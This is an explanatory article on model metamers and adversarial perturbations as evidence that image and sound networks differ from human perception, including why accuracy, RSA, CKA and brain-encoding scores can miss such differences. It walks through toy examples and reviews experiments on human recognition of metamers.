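# Model metamers and adversarial examples as evidence of hidden differences between human and machine perception

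## What it means for a network and a person to treat two inputs as the same

Artificial neural networks recognise objects in photographs and words in recordings about as accurately as people do on many standard tests, and neuroscientists use them as models of human sight and hearing. But a network can label inputs correctly and still differ from people in which inputs it treats as the same. Two kinds of constructed input reveal such differences. A model metamer is an image or sound synthesised so that a network's internal response to it matches the response to a natural image or sound, yet people often cannot recognise it. An adversarial perturbation is a small, optimised change to an input that alters a network's answer, although people barely notice the change and still see or hear the same thing.

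A network "treats two inputs as the same" when certain numbers inside it are equal for both inputs. The phrase does not imply that the network judges them to be the same.

### From pixels to activations

A colour photograph enters a network as a list of numbers, three for each pixel. The network consists of many small calculating units, each of which multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the products and usually passes the total through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero (Stanford CS231n course notes, *Convolutional Neural Networks*). Units that work side by side form a layer. A layer's outputs are called its activations, and they are the inputs to the next layer. The last layer produces one score per category, and the category with the highest score is the network's answer. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels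 of the training images. A stage is any layer, or block of layers, whose activations a researcher can read.

ResNet-50, which recurs in the metamer experiments, is the 50-layer version of a family of networks described in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). It takes images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. Its first stage turns these into a grid of 112 by 112 positions with 64 numbers at each, about 803,000 in all. Later stages have coarser grids and more numbers per position, ending with a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. The network averages over that grid to get 2,048 numbers, from which the final layer computes 1,000 scores, one for each category in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

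Other designs arrange the numbers differently. DINOv2, a vision transformer, divides a 448-by-448-pixel image into 1,024 square patches and represents each patch by 768 numbers. The sound networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) begin with a fixed step that imitates the inner ear. It converts a recording into a cochleagram, a chart of the sound's strength in each frequency channel over time. Learned stages then process the chart and score candidate words.

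These networks are feedforward, meaning that each stage receives only the output of the stage before it. If two photographs produce identical activations at the third stage, they also produce identical activations at every later stage, up to the final scores, because each stage performs the same arithmetic on the same numbers. The later stages therefore cannot recover any difference between the photographs. Two photographs that match at a late stage can still differ at every earlier one.

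ResNets contain shortcut connections, which carry a block's input around the block and add it to the block's output. Two inputs could produce the same activations on the path through the block but different ones on the shortcut, and that difference would reach later layers. Feather and colleagues therefore matched activations only at points where all the branches converge.

Setting negative totals to zero and subsampling, which thins out the grid, are two common operations that cause the merging. A stage can merge distinct inputs in this way even if it holds more numbers than the image did. Recognition also requires some merging, so it matters which differences a network discards. A network that names objects has to give the same answer under different lighting and from different angles, and one that recognises words has to do so for different speakers.

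### Invariance and sensitivity

Write F(x) for the list of activations that a chosen stage produces for an input x. A change δ is an invariance of that stage at x if F(x + δ) = F(x). Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, gather all the inputs that such changes lead to into one set, the pre-image of x:

{ x′ : F(x′) = F(x) }

The same definition applies to the network's final scores or to its answer alone. Inputs with equal activations at some stage have equal scores, and inputs with equal scores get the same answer. But two photographs can both be classified as "bear" with quite different scores, and two photographs with identical scores can have different activations at an earlier stage.

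Sensitivity is a matter of degree: how much the response moves when the input changes by a given amount. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, define it through the Fisher information matrix, a statistical measure of how well an ideal observer could detect a small change from noisy responses. For a network whose activations carry equal, independent random noise, scaled to a variance of one, the definition comes down to

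d(x; δ) = √(δᵀ Jᵀ J δ) = ‖J δ‖

where J, the Jacobian, is the table of rates at which each activation changes with each input number near x. In words, sensitivity to a small change is the distance that the change moves the activations.

A single unit can respond to a small change in its input but not to a much larger one. For example, a unit that takes three numbers with weights (1, 1, 0) responds with the sum of the first two. The inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 9) both give a response of 1, although they differ in every number and are about 9.1 apart. Raising the first number of (1, 0, 0) from 1 to 1.1 moves the input by only 0.1, but it changes the response to 1.1.

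The Jacobian of this unit is its row of weights, so its sensitivity to a change is the size of the sum of the changes in the first two numbers. For the small step, that is 0.1. In some directions the sensitivity is zero however large the change is. This happens when only the third number changes, or when the first number rises by exactly as much as the second falls.

Adding a second unit, with weights (0, 0, 1), gives the stage two activations. It now responds to (1, 0, 0) with (1, 0) and to (0, 1, 9) with (1, 9), so the two inputs no longer produce the same response. The inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) still both produce (1, 0). A stage's invariances are the differences between inputs that change none of its units' activations.

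A real network is not linear, so its Jacobian varies from one image to the next, and sensitivity describes the network's behaviour only near a particular image. Invariance is defined over all possible images, so an input with the same activations as the photograph may be too far from it for local measurements to reveal.

### Metamers and the four sets of inputs

The word "metamer" comes from colour science. Daylight vision begins with three types of cone cell in the retina, and a cone's output depends only on the rate at which it absorbs light, whatever the wavelength. *Deriving the cone fundamentals* (Wandell, Goossens and Brainard, 2024) describes a light as a list of its energies at sampled wavelengths. Sampling every 5 nanometres from 380 to 780 gives 81 numbers, which the eye reduces to three weighted sums, much as the unit above reduces three numbers to one. Two lights with the same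 three sums look the same in the same surroundings, however much their spectra differ. *Formulae for generating standard and individual human cone spectral sensitivities* (Stockman and Rider, 2023) gives the textbook example of a yellow light that matches a mixture of red and green. In the nineteenth century James Clerk Maxwell showed that such lights are physically different, because a coloured filter held between the eye and a matching pair could break the match. Matches also vary between observers. People who lack one type of cone can match any light with two primary lights where others need three, and differences in the lens and pigments of the eye also change which lights match.

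Vision scientists later extended the idea from colour to texture, cluttered peripheral vision and whole scenes. What counts as "cannot tell apart" then depends on the viewing conditions. In *Generating metamers of human scene understanding*, Raina, Leite and colleagues (2026) let 45 participants look at a photograph for between one and ten eye fixations. After a five-second gap, the participants saw a second image for a fifth of a second and judged whether it was the same. A generated image counted as a metamer if a participant answered "same", though that participant might well have found differences if shown both pictures side by side.

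For networks, Feather and colleagues start from one reference input and define four sets around it. With a photograph of a bear as the reference, the sets are these:

| | People | A network |
|---|---|---|
| Same category as the photograph | All inputs that people would call a bear | All inputs that the network labels "bear" |
| No difference from the photograph | Inputs that people cannot tell from it (human metamers) | Inputs with matching activations at a chosen stage (model metamers) |

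In each column, the lower set lies inside the upper one. If people cannot tell an image from the photograph, they also call it a bear, and if an image produces the same activations as the photograph, the network gives it the same label. The set of model metamers depends on the stage, and it stays the same or grows from each stage to the next. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) calls model metamers "identically represented inputs". The definitions don't determine whether the sets in one column match those in the other, so this has to be tested by experiment.

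Feather and colleagues consider it too strict to require that model metamers also be human metamers. A person can tell two pictures apart by any difference, including ones irrelevant to naming the object, while most of these networks learn a single task. A network that names animals may properly discard which way a bear is facing, so it is fairer to require only that people still call the model metamer a bear. Researchers also cannot compute the set of human metamers, because they can read every activation in a network but have no comparable access to a brain, so they must ask people for judgements.

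### Two independent ways to fail

A network's activations can stay the same when an image changes in ways that people notice. Some of the network's metamers then fall outside the human category, so people see no bear in an image whose activations match those of the bear. Jacobsen and colleagues describe this as too much invariance to changes that matter for the task. They also describe the opposite problem, too much sensitivity to changes that don't matter for the task. In that case some human metamers fall outside the network's category, and the label changes even though people see the same bear.

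Either failure can occur without the other. With the three-number inputs, for example, a person might notice only the first and third numbers.

- A network that registers only the first number ignores something this person notices (the third) and reacts to nothing that the person ignores.
- A network that registers all three numbers separately misses nothing, but it reacts to the second.
- The unit with weights (1, 1, 0) has both faults. It gives (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 9) the same response, and it separates (1, 0, 0) from (1, 0.5, 0), which look identical to the person.
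- A network that registers the first and third numbers separately has neither.

The two failures are independent in how a network behaves around a given reference, but they don't sort misread pictures into separate groups. Take a picture that people call a dog and a network labels "bear". Compared with a similar dog photograph that the network labels correctly, the network has reacted to a change that people consider irrelevant, while compared with a bear photograph, it has ignored a change that people consider decisive. Jacobsen and colleagues show formally that when the size of the change has no limit, the same input can be an example of either failure, depending on the starting point.

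Correcting one of these failures does not necessarily correct the other. Adversarial training generates adversarial perturbations while a network is learning and teaches the network to give the altered inputs their original labels. If it succeeded completely, the network would classify every human metamer of the bear photograph as a bear, but people still might not recognise the network's own metamers. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that defences against excess sensitivity can even make excess invariance worse.

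### From familiar inputs to new ones

People usually form their expectations of a network from a sample of its behavior. When they agree with its labels for some photographs, they assume they will agree with its labels for others. Does agreement on familiar inputs justify expecting agreement on new ones?

Recognition requires certain invariances, such as to lighting, pose or a speaker's identity, so a network that has learned the task well might be expected to share them with people. This is one reason neuroscientists took an interest in such networks as models of the senses. But a sample constrains only the differences that occur in it. Suppose every familiar input is a list of three numbers ending in zero. A unit with weights (1, 1, 0), which adds the first two numbers and ignores the third, then agrees with an observer who adds all three. At (0, 1, 9), the observer's total is 10 and the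 unit's response is 1.

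## What accuracy and similarity scores cannot detect

Researchers usually use a single number, computed from a fixed set of inputs, to summarize how closely a network resembles people, a brain or another network. Test accuracy compares answers. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA) compare patterns of activations, and an encoding model's score measures how well activations predict recorded brain responses. The way each score is defined leaves out some information, and the score describes only the inputs used to compute it.

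### How the scores work

Test accuracy is the share of inputs outside the training set for which the network's top-scoring category matches the label. Two networks with 90% accuracy can fail on different images, and even networks that give identical answers can base them on different features of the image.

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) set out the steps of RSA in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. A researcher presents the same n inputs to two systems, records the responses and computes, within each system, the distance between the responses to every pair of inputs. This gives each system a table of n(n − 1)/2 distances, and the RSA score is the correlation between the two tables. Because RSA compares only these distances and never matches the units of one system with those of the other, it can compare a network with a brain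 scan or with human ratings, but it cannot show which features of the inputs produce the distances. With Euclidean distances, rotating or uniformly rescaling a system's activations also leaves the score unchanged.

For linear CKA, let X and Y be the two systems' activations, with one row per input and one column per unit, and subtract each column's average from it. Then, as *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) gives the formula,

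CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. Up to a constant factor, XᵀY lists the covariance of every unit in one system with every unit in the other. The score runs from 0 to 1. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), which proposed CKA for comparing networks, starts from the same idea as RSA: measure how similar each pair of inputs is within each network, then compare the two patterns. Rotating all the activations or rescaling them uniformly leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching a single unit does not.

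An encoding model combines a network, whose weights stay fixed, with a regression that researchers fit to brain data. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records activity in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. For each voxel, the regression finds a weighted sum of the network's activations that predicts the voxel's responses to training images. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses to new images. An activation that doesn't help with this prediction gets little weight, even if it strongly affects the network's output.

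### Features that vary together

Suppose four images have shape and texture values of (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). One system responds with the shape value and another with the texture value. Their distance tables are identical, with neighbouring images 1 apart and the first and last images 3 apart. RSA and CKA both equal 1, and a regression predicts either system's responses from the other's without error.

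Suppose we add a fifth image with values (0, 3). It is a metamer of the image at (0, 0) for the shape system and of the image at (3, 3) for the texture system, because each system gives the same response to both images in its pair. Over all five images, RSA drops to about −0.19 and CKA to about 0.22. Both scores can therefore detect the difference between the systems, but only if the images include one whose shape and texture values differ.

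In natural photographs, different features often vary together. Dujmović and colleagues give the example of glossy balloons and light bulbs, which resemble each other in both shape and reflectance, while dogs and light bulbs differ in both. On such images, a system that encodes only reflectance and one that encodes only shape can have similar distance tables. Dujmović and colleagues call this the "mimic effect", and they tested it with VGG-16, a standard image network, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They trained one network on the ordinary photographs and others on copies with one added pixel, whose position indicated the category. In one condition, the distances between the ten pixel positions followed the distances between the categories in the ordinary network's activations.

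The networks trained with the pixel classified test images perfectly when the pixel was present and at about chance when it was absent, so they had learned to rely on it alone. Yet with the pixel present, the RSA score between such a network and the ordinary network was about as high as between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to the ordinary network's distances. In a similar experiment using recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area involved in recognising objects, networks that relied only on a small added patch matched the RSA score of a network trained conventionally on photographs.

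Dujmović and colleagues first placed the pixels by copying the target system's distances. In their last experiment they used only the hierarchy of categories, placing the pixels for animate things near one another and away from those for inanimate things. Networks trained on these images correlated with human brain responses as well as a network trained on natural images did. Many ordinary features, such as colour or texture, could plausibly follow the same hierarchy, which makes the concern realistic rather than contrived. This doesn't show that a confound produced any particular published result, and the researchers acknowledge that the actual confound would be hard to find in such complex images. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* recommends manipulating images to break these confounding correlations, as the image at (0, 3) does.

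In linear networks, it is possible to work out exactly what the training data do not determine. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies two-layer networks with no non-linear step, whose output is W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are the layers' weights. It separates the directions in which inputs can vary into those relevant to the task, those that vary in the training data but are irrelevant, and those in which the training data never vary. In one class of solutions, which keeps the hidden activations and output weights as small as possible, the training data completely determine the similarity table but not the response to the directions in which they never vary. Two such networks can therefore have identical similarity tables and outputs for all the training inputs and still give different outputs for a new one. The example in which the third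 number was always zero is a simple case.

Solutions whose weights are, taken together, as small as possible lack this freedom, so training that favours small weights may reduce it. Braun and colleagues also tested a non-linear network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They altered its weights only along directions absent from the images, which left its outputs on those images unchanged. When they added noise to the inputs, the altered network made more errors than the original.

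### Features with little variance

A score can also fail to reflect a difference that the test images do bring out. Suppose system A responds to shape and texture, and system B to shape and background colour, with one unit for each feature. The three features are uncorrelated across the test images, and shape accounts for 99% of the variance in each system. Only shape contributes to the numerator of CKA, which is 0.99², or 0.9801. The denominator is 0.99² + 0.01², or 0.9802, so CKA is about 0.9999. Because CKA squares the shares of variance, small shares barely affect it. Even if texture and background colour each accounted for 10% of the variance in their system, the score would be about 0.988.

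The systems still differ in how they represent texture and background colour. Two images that differ only in texture are metamers for system B but not for system A. A feature with small variance can also have a large effect on the answer. Texture typically varies about a tenth as much as shape in system A's activations, but a later stage can compensate by giving texture ten times the weight.

Features also account for very unequal shares of the variance in a trained network's internal activity. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to output two features of a list of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd or even. The networks output both features perfectly on new lists, but the easy feature accounted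 for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the two main directions of variation reflected it almost exclusively. Training the networks on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in networks for images and language, although some combinations of network design and training method reversed them.

RSA or CKA scores for such networks would therefore mostly reflect the easy feature. The dominant variation may even be unrelated to the task. In a simulation from *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), task-irrelevant variation shared by two systems overwhelmed the task-related part of their RSA score.

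In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) tested whether differences that similarity scores miss have practical consequences. They trained small networks on MNIST and pushed the units of some of them to specialise in particular digits. All the networks were about 98.5% accurate on clear digits. The specialised networks were as similar to ordinary ones (RSA 0.961, CKA 0.976) as ordinary networks were to each other (RSA 0.958, CKA 0.976). On heavily blurred digits, though, the ordinary networks averaged 31.8% accuracy and the specialised ones 28.2%. The gap is modest, but neither accuracy on clear digits nor the RSA and CKA scores revealed it.

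### Scores that are too high or too low

Similarity scores can be high for two systems that have learned nothing in common. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) points out that two networks with random weights may score high because both preserve similarities that already exist among the input images. The paper proposes a version of CKA that removes the effect of these input similarities. On 20 CIFAR-10 images, this version gave 0.43 for two random networks and 0.72 for a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version.

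*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the CKA expected by chance also grows with the number of units relative to the number of inputs. Searching many pairs of layers for the best match raises the reported score further. To correct for this, the researchers shuffle which response belongs to which input, recompute the score many times and count only similarity above that baseline. Earlier studies had reported that larger image and language networks converge on the same overall similarity structure. After the correction, this trend largely disappeared, although each input's nearest neighbours were still similar across networks.

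The opposite error occurs when two systems do the same job but receive a low similarity score. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes a simple model in which four neurons encode an angle. Their preferred angles are 90 degrees apart, and each neuron responds to half the circle. Turning all four preferred angles by the same amount loses no information, because a readout adjusted to match still recovers every angle exactly. But the turn can change how similar the responses to different test angles are. If the preferred angles coincide with four test angles, each test angle activates one neuron, and the similarity between any two is zero. After a turn of 45 degrees, each test angle activates two neurons, and neighbouring test angles have a similarity of one half.

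Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth then trained 1,000 networks to reconstruct rotated copies of a single handwritten character. CKA between two networks fell steadily as the offset between their preferred angles grew (r = −0.91), but the offset had no clear relation to reconstruction error (r = 0.03). The effect shrinks when many broadly tuned neurons cover the range of angles. The networks are equivalent only for tasks in which no orientation is special.

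Braun and colleagues found that hidden activations could vary even more freely in networks that classify digits. They rearranged a network's hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing its predicted label for any training image. In their linear networks, RSA tracked function reliably only when a further requirement, such as resistance to noise in the weights, limited the similarity table to one form.

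### What a high score guarantees

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that representational similarity implies functional similarity, which appears to support a more favourable view of similarity scores. In the paper, two sets of activations are representationally similar if they contain exactly the same information about the input, and functionally similar for a task if they contain the same information about the correct answer. Since the answer depends only on the input, activations that carry the same information about the input also carry the same information about the answer. The reverse doesn't hold, because two networks can solve a task equally well while discarding different irrelevant details.

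For practical use, Almudévar and Ortega restrict how one set of activations may be converted into the other, for example to rotations with uniform rescaling. Their proof then requires that the input fully determine the activations, that the permitted conversions map each set to the other without loss, and that applying two permitted conversions in a row also be a permitted conversion.

One study converted activations from one image network and fed them into the later layers of another, using 58 networks and 12,459 pairs of layers. As representational similarity approached 1, so did the probability that accuracy stayed above 95% of its original level. In networks without convolutional layers, the similarity scores CKA and RSA closely tracked the study's own measure of similarity (R² of 0.937 and 0.912). This is good evidence that when the similarity score is very high, the converted activations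 still support accurate performance on inputs like those measured, at least between networks of the same general type.

The guarantee covers only inputs from the probability distribution used in the definitions. If that distribution included every possible image and conversion were lossless in both directions, any two images with the same activations in one network would also have the same activations in the other, so the networks would share their metamers. A score from a sample of photographs can't establish this. The theorem applies to the four images in the shape and texture example, since either system's response determines the other's. But it implies nothing about the image at (0, 3), which has zero probability in that set. The problem is different in the example with a CKA of 0.9999, where converting system A's activations into system B's loses the texture, so the condition of lossless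 conversion isn't met.

Two networks can also be functionally similar in this sense and still give different answers, because the definition concerns what a suitable readout could extract from them. If the definition allows conversions between their activations that stretch distances, a change that barely moves one network's activations may move the other's a long way.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) asks the converse question, when aligned networks must have a high CKA. Networks that compute the same function can still have a raw CKA well below 1, because duplicated or rescaled features can lower it. After a correction for such features, exact alignment implies a perfect score. The result for a given task holds almost everywhere on that task's inputs, and if those inputs fill a whole region, continuity extends it to every point there. But a finite set of photographs doesn't fill a region.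 Each photograph can be changed slightly in countless ways that nobody has measured, and adversarial perturbations are found by searching among these changes.

### Networks that predict the brain equally well

McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, ran that kind of search on encoding models. They started with 14 pretrained networks that earlier studies had compared with brain data: eight convolutional networks (including ResNet-50), three vision transformers and three networks trained on images and text. They used fMRI recordings from the public Natural Scenes Dataset, taken from four people who had each viewed the same 1,000 photographs three times. They analyzed three brain regions: one that responds most strongly to faces, one to bodies and one to scenes.

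For each network, person and region, McNeal and Ratan Murty selected the stage that best predicted the responses. They used 485 photographs to fit the regression and 515 to test it. The networks predicted the responses about equally well, with a normalised variance in accuracy of 0.001 across networks. This result leaves a lot undetermined, because the last grid of ResNet-50 alone has about 100,000 activations, far too many for their weights to be determined independently from 485 photographs.

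The perturbation test measures how far a small change to a photograph can move the predicted response of a voxel:

s = max |r(x + δ) − r(x)|, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

An algorithm follows the gradient of the predicted response r, once to raise r and once to lower it, and only the larger effect is counted. In most of the analyses, the perturbation budget ε was 5, measured as Euclidean distance with pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of this size, spread evenly over the 150,528 pixel values in an image, would shift each by about 1.3% of its range. A pilot experiment indicated that people could not detect noise of this strength. As a control, McNeal and Ratan Murty shuffled each perturbation into random noise of the same size.

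The encoding models built on standard networks were fragile. One that used a version of ResNet-50 trained on images with captions correctly predicted that the face region would respond strongly to a face. A barely visible perturbation pushed that prediction far outside its expected range, while the shuffled noise had little or no effect. All the standard networks were highly sensitive even at a perturbation budget of 1, though BLIP2, one of the image-and-text networks, was less sensitive than the rest. Sensitivity varied much more between networks than prediction accuracy did, so it distinguished them better. Feather and colleagues likewise found that brain benchmarks were only weakly related to whether people recognise a network's metamers.

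The networks were also vulnerable to different perturbations. McNeal and Ratan Murty averaged the predicted responses of the 50 best voxels in a region, used a single gradient step on that average to make a perturbation for one network, and applied it to the others. Perturbations that strongly affected their target network had little effect on other standard networks. Jacobian analysis also showed that, for two standard networks, the directions in image space that changed the predictions most were nearly perpendicular.

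Robust networks, which were versions of ResNet-50 adversarially trained at varying strengths, predicted brain responses about as accurately as the standard networks but were much less sensitive to perturbations. Perturbations made for standard networks barely affected the robust ones, while those made for robust networks transferred somewhat better, especially to other robust networks.

In a further test, McNeal and Ratan Murty raised the allowed perturbation size for each network until the perturbation changed its prediction by a fixed amount. Robust networks needed much larger changes, and these were visibly meaningful. Perturbations aimed at the face region made a picture look more or less like a face, and those meant to increase the scene region's response turned people into parts of the background. These perturbations transferred well to other networks, and better than noise of the same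 size. Some of that transfer is unsurprising, since any reasonable model of a face region should respond to a picture that has become more face-like.

Nobody has yet shown the perturbed images to people in a scanner, and McNeal and Ratan Murty say that the effect of such targeted noise on voxels is unknown. Their conclusion that standard networks depart from the brain therefore assumes that an invisible change to an image barely alters the brain's response. Even without that assumption, it is informative that the perturbations don't transfer between models. When one encoding model predicts a large change in a region's response to a perturbed photograph and another predicts almost none, at least one of them is wrong about the brain, although both predicted its responses to ordinary photographs equally well.

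## Model metamers and the test of human recognition

Model metamers are inputs that may differ greatly from a photograph or recording but leave a network's activations unchanged. Researchers generate them and then ask people what they see or hear. McNeal and Ratan Murty did the reverse, searching for small changes to a photograph that greatly change a predicted response. Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019), in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, used metamers to compare networks for vision and hearing with people. Computer scientists had already used similar techniques to visualise what networks represent, but they had often added constraints that made the images look more natural and had seldom measured whether people could recognise the results. A larger study by Feather and colleagues (2023) covered more than 40 networks and 390 participants.

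### How to synthesise a metamer

The researchers run a natural image or sound through the network and record its activations, A, at the chosen stage. They then create a second input of white noise, which is random and has no structure. For most image networks, each pixel value starts close to mid-grey. Noise favours no category of object, so the starting point does not steer the result towards one. The noise produces activations A′, and the mismatch between the two is

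‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

which is 0 for a perfect match. For every number in the input, an algorithm works out whether raising or lowering it would reduce the mismatch, and then shifts all the numbers slightly in the helpful direction. This is gradient descent, the method that also trains networks. In training, the inputs stay fixed and the weights change, whereas here the weights stay fixed and the input changes. Feather and colleagues took 24,000 steps for each metamer, with a limit on the size of a step that they halved after every 3,000.

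For example, the unit with weights (1, 1, 0) gives a response of 1 to the natural input (1, 0, 0) and 0.6 to the noise (0.2, 0.4, 0.7). Raising the first or second number brings the response closer to 1, while changing the third has no effect. Gradient descent therefore raises the first two equally and stops at (0.4, 0.6, 0.7). The third number and the difference between the first two stay as they were in the noise, because neither affects the response. In a real, non-linear network, the properties of the input that affect a stage's response are harder to separate from those that don't, but the noise still remains in the properties that don't. If most of what people use to recognise a bear has no effect on a stage's response, that stage's metamer of a bear can look like static.

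How much a stage can ignore depends partly on its size. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, apply the method to networks that process graphs, such as citation networks, and give a formula for the freedom that remains near a given input. The number of independent directions in which the input can change without moving the activations is

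d − r

where d is the count of numbers in the input and r is the rank of the Jacobian, meaning the number of independent directions to which the activations do respond. For the three-number unit this is 3 − 1 = 2. ResNet-50 reduces an image of 150,528 numbers to 2,048 just before its final layer, so r is at most 2,048 there, and at least 148,480 directions are free. Since recognition requires invariance, this number alone does not make a network unlike people. What matters is whether people still see a bear after the changes that the network ignores.

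Gradient descent gets close to a match but never reaches it exactly, so Feather and colleagues applied two checks before they showed a metamer to anyone. First, the network's activations for the metamer had to match those for the natural input far better than chance. They estimated chance by comparing the activations for a million randomly chosen pairs of training images or sounds, and kept a metamer only if its match fell outside the range for those pairs on each of three measures (two kinds of correlation and a signal-to-noise ratio). Second, the network had to give the metamer and the natural input the same label, in case a small leftover mismatch grew in later stages. For networks without a classifier, the researchers trained a simple one on top. Very few metamers passed the first check but failed the second.

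### Why people name the metamer

Feather and colleagues asked people to name what each metamer showed. Requiring metamers to be indistinguishable from the originals would be too strict, since people can use differences irrelevant to recognition. A network whose metamers people cannot name would also fail this stricter test, because anyone who cannot see a bear in the metamer could tell it from the photograph of the bear.

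Metamers from a network's early stages usually look almost identical to the original because the network has discarded little information by then, so they pass the test of human recognition. Some networks' later metamers also pass because people can still name them, even though they look visibly different from the original.

If a network reproduced everything the human visual system does when it recognises objects, people would recognise its metamers from every stage. A single stage with unrecognisable metamers therefore rules out the network as a description of human recognition, but it does not show that the brain contains nothing like that stage. For example, there is good evidence that people use statistics of a sound averaged over time. Yet when Feather and colleagues synthesised speech that matched a recording only in such statistics, people could not recognise the words. The statistics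 may well be present in the auditory system, but they cannot account for speech recognition on their own.

Passing the test establishes much less than failing it. An identity mapping, which copies its input unchanged, recognises nothing, yet it would pass perfectly because the only input that matches a photograph is the photograph itself. A network could also pass while reacting to many changes that people ignore, since the test detects only excess invariance. Feather and colleagues therefore recommend it as one test among several, alongside accuracy and comparisons with the brain.

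### The two recognition tasks

For the image task, the researchers used 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, bicycle, keyboard and oven. Participants saw each image for 0.3 seconds, followed by 0.3 seconds of visual noise, and then clicked one of 16 icons. Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. Each participant saw only one version of each photograph, either the original or a single metamer, so nobody could identify a metamer by remembering the original.

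Screening was important because the experiments ran online. Of 417 people who tried a short demonstration, 341 went on to the main task. The researchers excluded anyone who missed more than one of 16 trials that showed a category's own icon. That left 270 participants across 12 image experiments, most of which had just over 20 people. In an earlier laboratory pilot, people had named 88.8% of natural images correctly, and the online participants did at least as well.

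In the sound task, people heard a two-second clip of speech and typed the word in the middle. They had 793 words to choose from, so guessing would be correct about 0.13% of the time. After a headphone check and similar screening, 120 participants remained across six experiments. People in the laboratory had identified the word in 86.3% of natural clips.

The image task is the easier of the two to guess at because it has only 16 options. A hint of an outline or a patch of sky can be enough to beat chance on a badly distorted picture, so a score well above the 6.25% chance level doesn't mean that a metamer looks much like its category.

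### Recognition falls at late stages

The first image experiment, with 22 participants, tested five networks trained on ImageNet, including AlexNet, from 2012, and VGG and ResNet networks from the next few years. At the time, the five ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 11th and 59th on Brain-Score, a benchmark of how well networks predict recordings from macaque visual cortex, so most were among the leading models of the primate visual system.

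People's recognition of the metamers declined with each successive stage and was close to chance at the last stages. The networks labelled their own metamers as accurately as the original photographs, as intended. Many of the late-stage metamers look like coloured static, and participants' errors on them had no detectable pattern, as would be expected if they were guessing.

More training data did not prevent the decline. In a second experiment, 21 participants saw metamers from five networks trained on much larger datasets. The networks came from three lines of work published between 2019 and 2022: CLIP, which learns from images and their captions; SWSL, which learns from very large numbers of loosely labelled images; and vision transformers. For all ten networks, the gap between human and network recognition widened significantly at later stages.

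The result was the same for hearing. Twenty participants listened to metamers from two networks trained to recognise words, one with the ResNet-50 design and one with nine stages. Their recognition fell sharply for metamers from late stages, which sound like noise.

The evidence suggests that people failed to recognise late-stage metamers because of the network's invariances, not because the algorithm matched them poorly to the natural input. Their activations typically had correlations close to 1 with those of the natural input, and the small variation in match quality did not predict which metamers people recognised. Other optimisation procedures changed how the metamers looked, but recognition stayed poor. A preference for smooth images made AlexNet's metamers easier to recognise, but adversarial training helped more.

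### Changes to training and design

All the networks in the first experiments except CLIP were trained at least partly on category labels, which animals and infants rarely get. This training may have made the metamers harder to recognise, because a network can learn to classify a picture as "bear" without preserving much else about it. Self-supervised networks learn without labels. They receive several altered versions of each image, such as different crops, and learn to give these versions similar activations. Feather and colleagues tested four such networks. SimCLR, MoCo v2 and BYOL share the ResNet-50 design, and IPCL uses a variant of AlexNet. Some had more recognisable metamers at intermediate stages than networks of the same design trained with labels, but at the final stages recognition again approached chance.

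This result is especially informative because self-supervised training aims directly at invariance. It specifies some changes to an image that should leave the activations similar, and in three of the four networks it also pushes apart the activations for different images, such as a bear and a bicycle. But those images are all photographs, so the training never penalises a network for giving static similar activations to a bear.

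A second possible explanation was that networks trained on ImageNet tend to rely on an object's texture, whereas people rely on its shape. Stylized ImageNet is a version of ImageNet whose photographs an algorithm has repainted to make texture a much less useful guide to the category, and networks trained on it rely more on shape. Twenty-one participants found metamers from a ResNet-50 and an AlexNet trained this way just as hard to recognise as metamers from the ordinary versions of those networks. A network can evidently rely more on shape, as people do, and still have the invariances that make its metamers unrecognisable.

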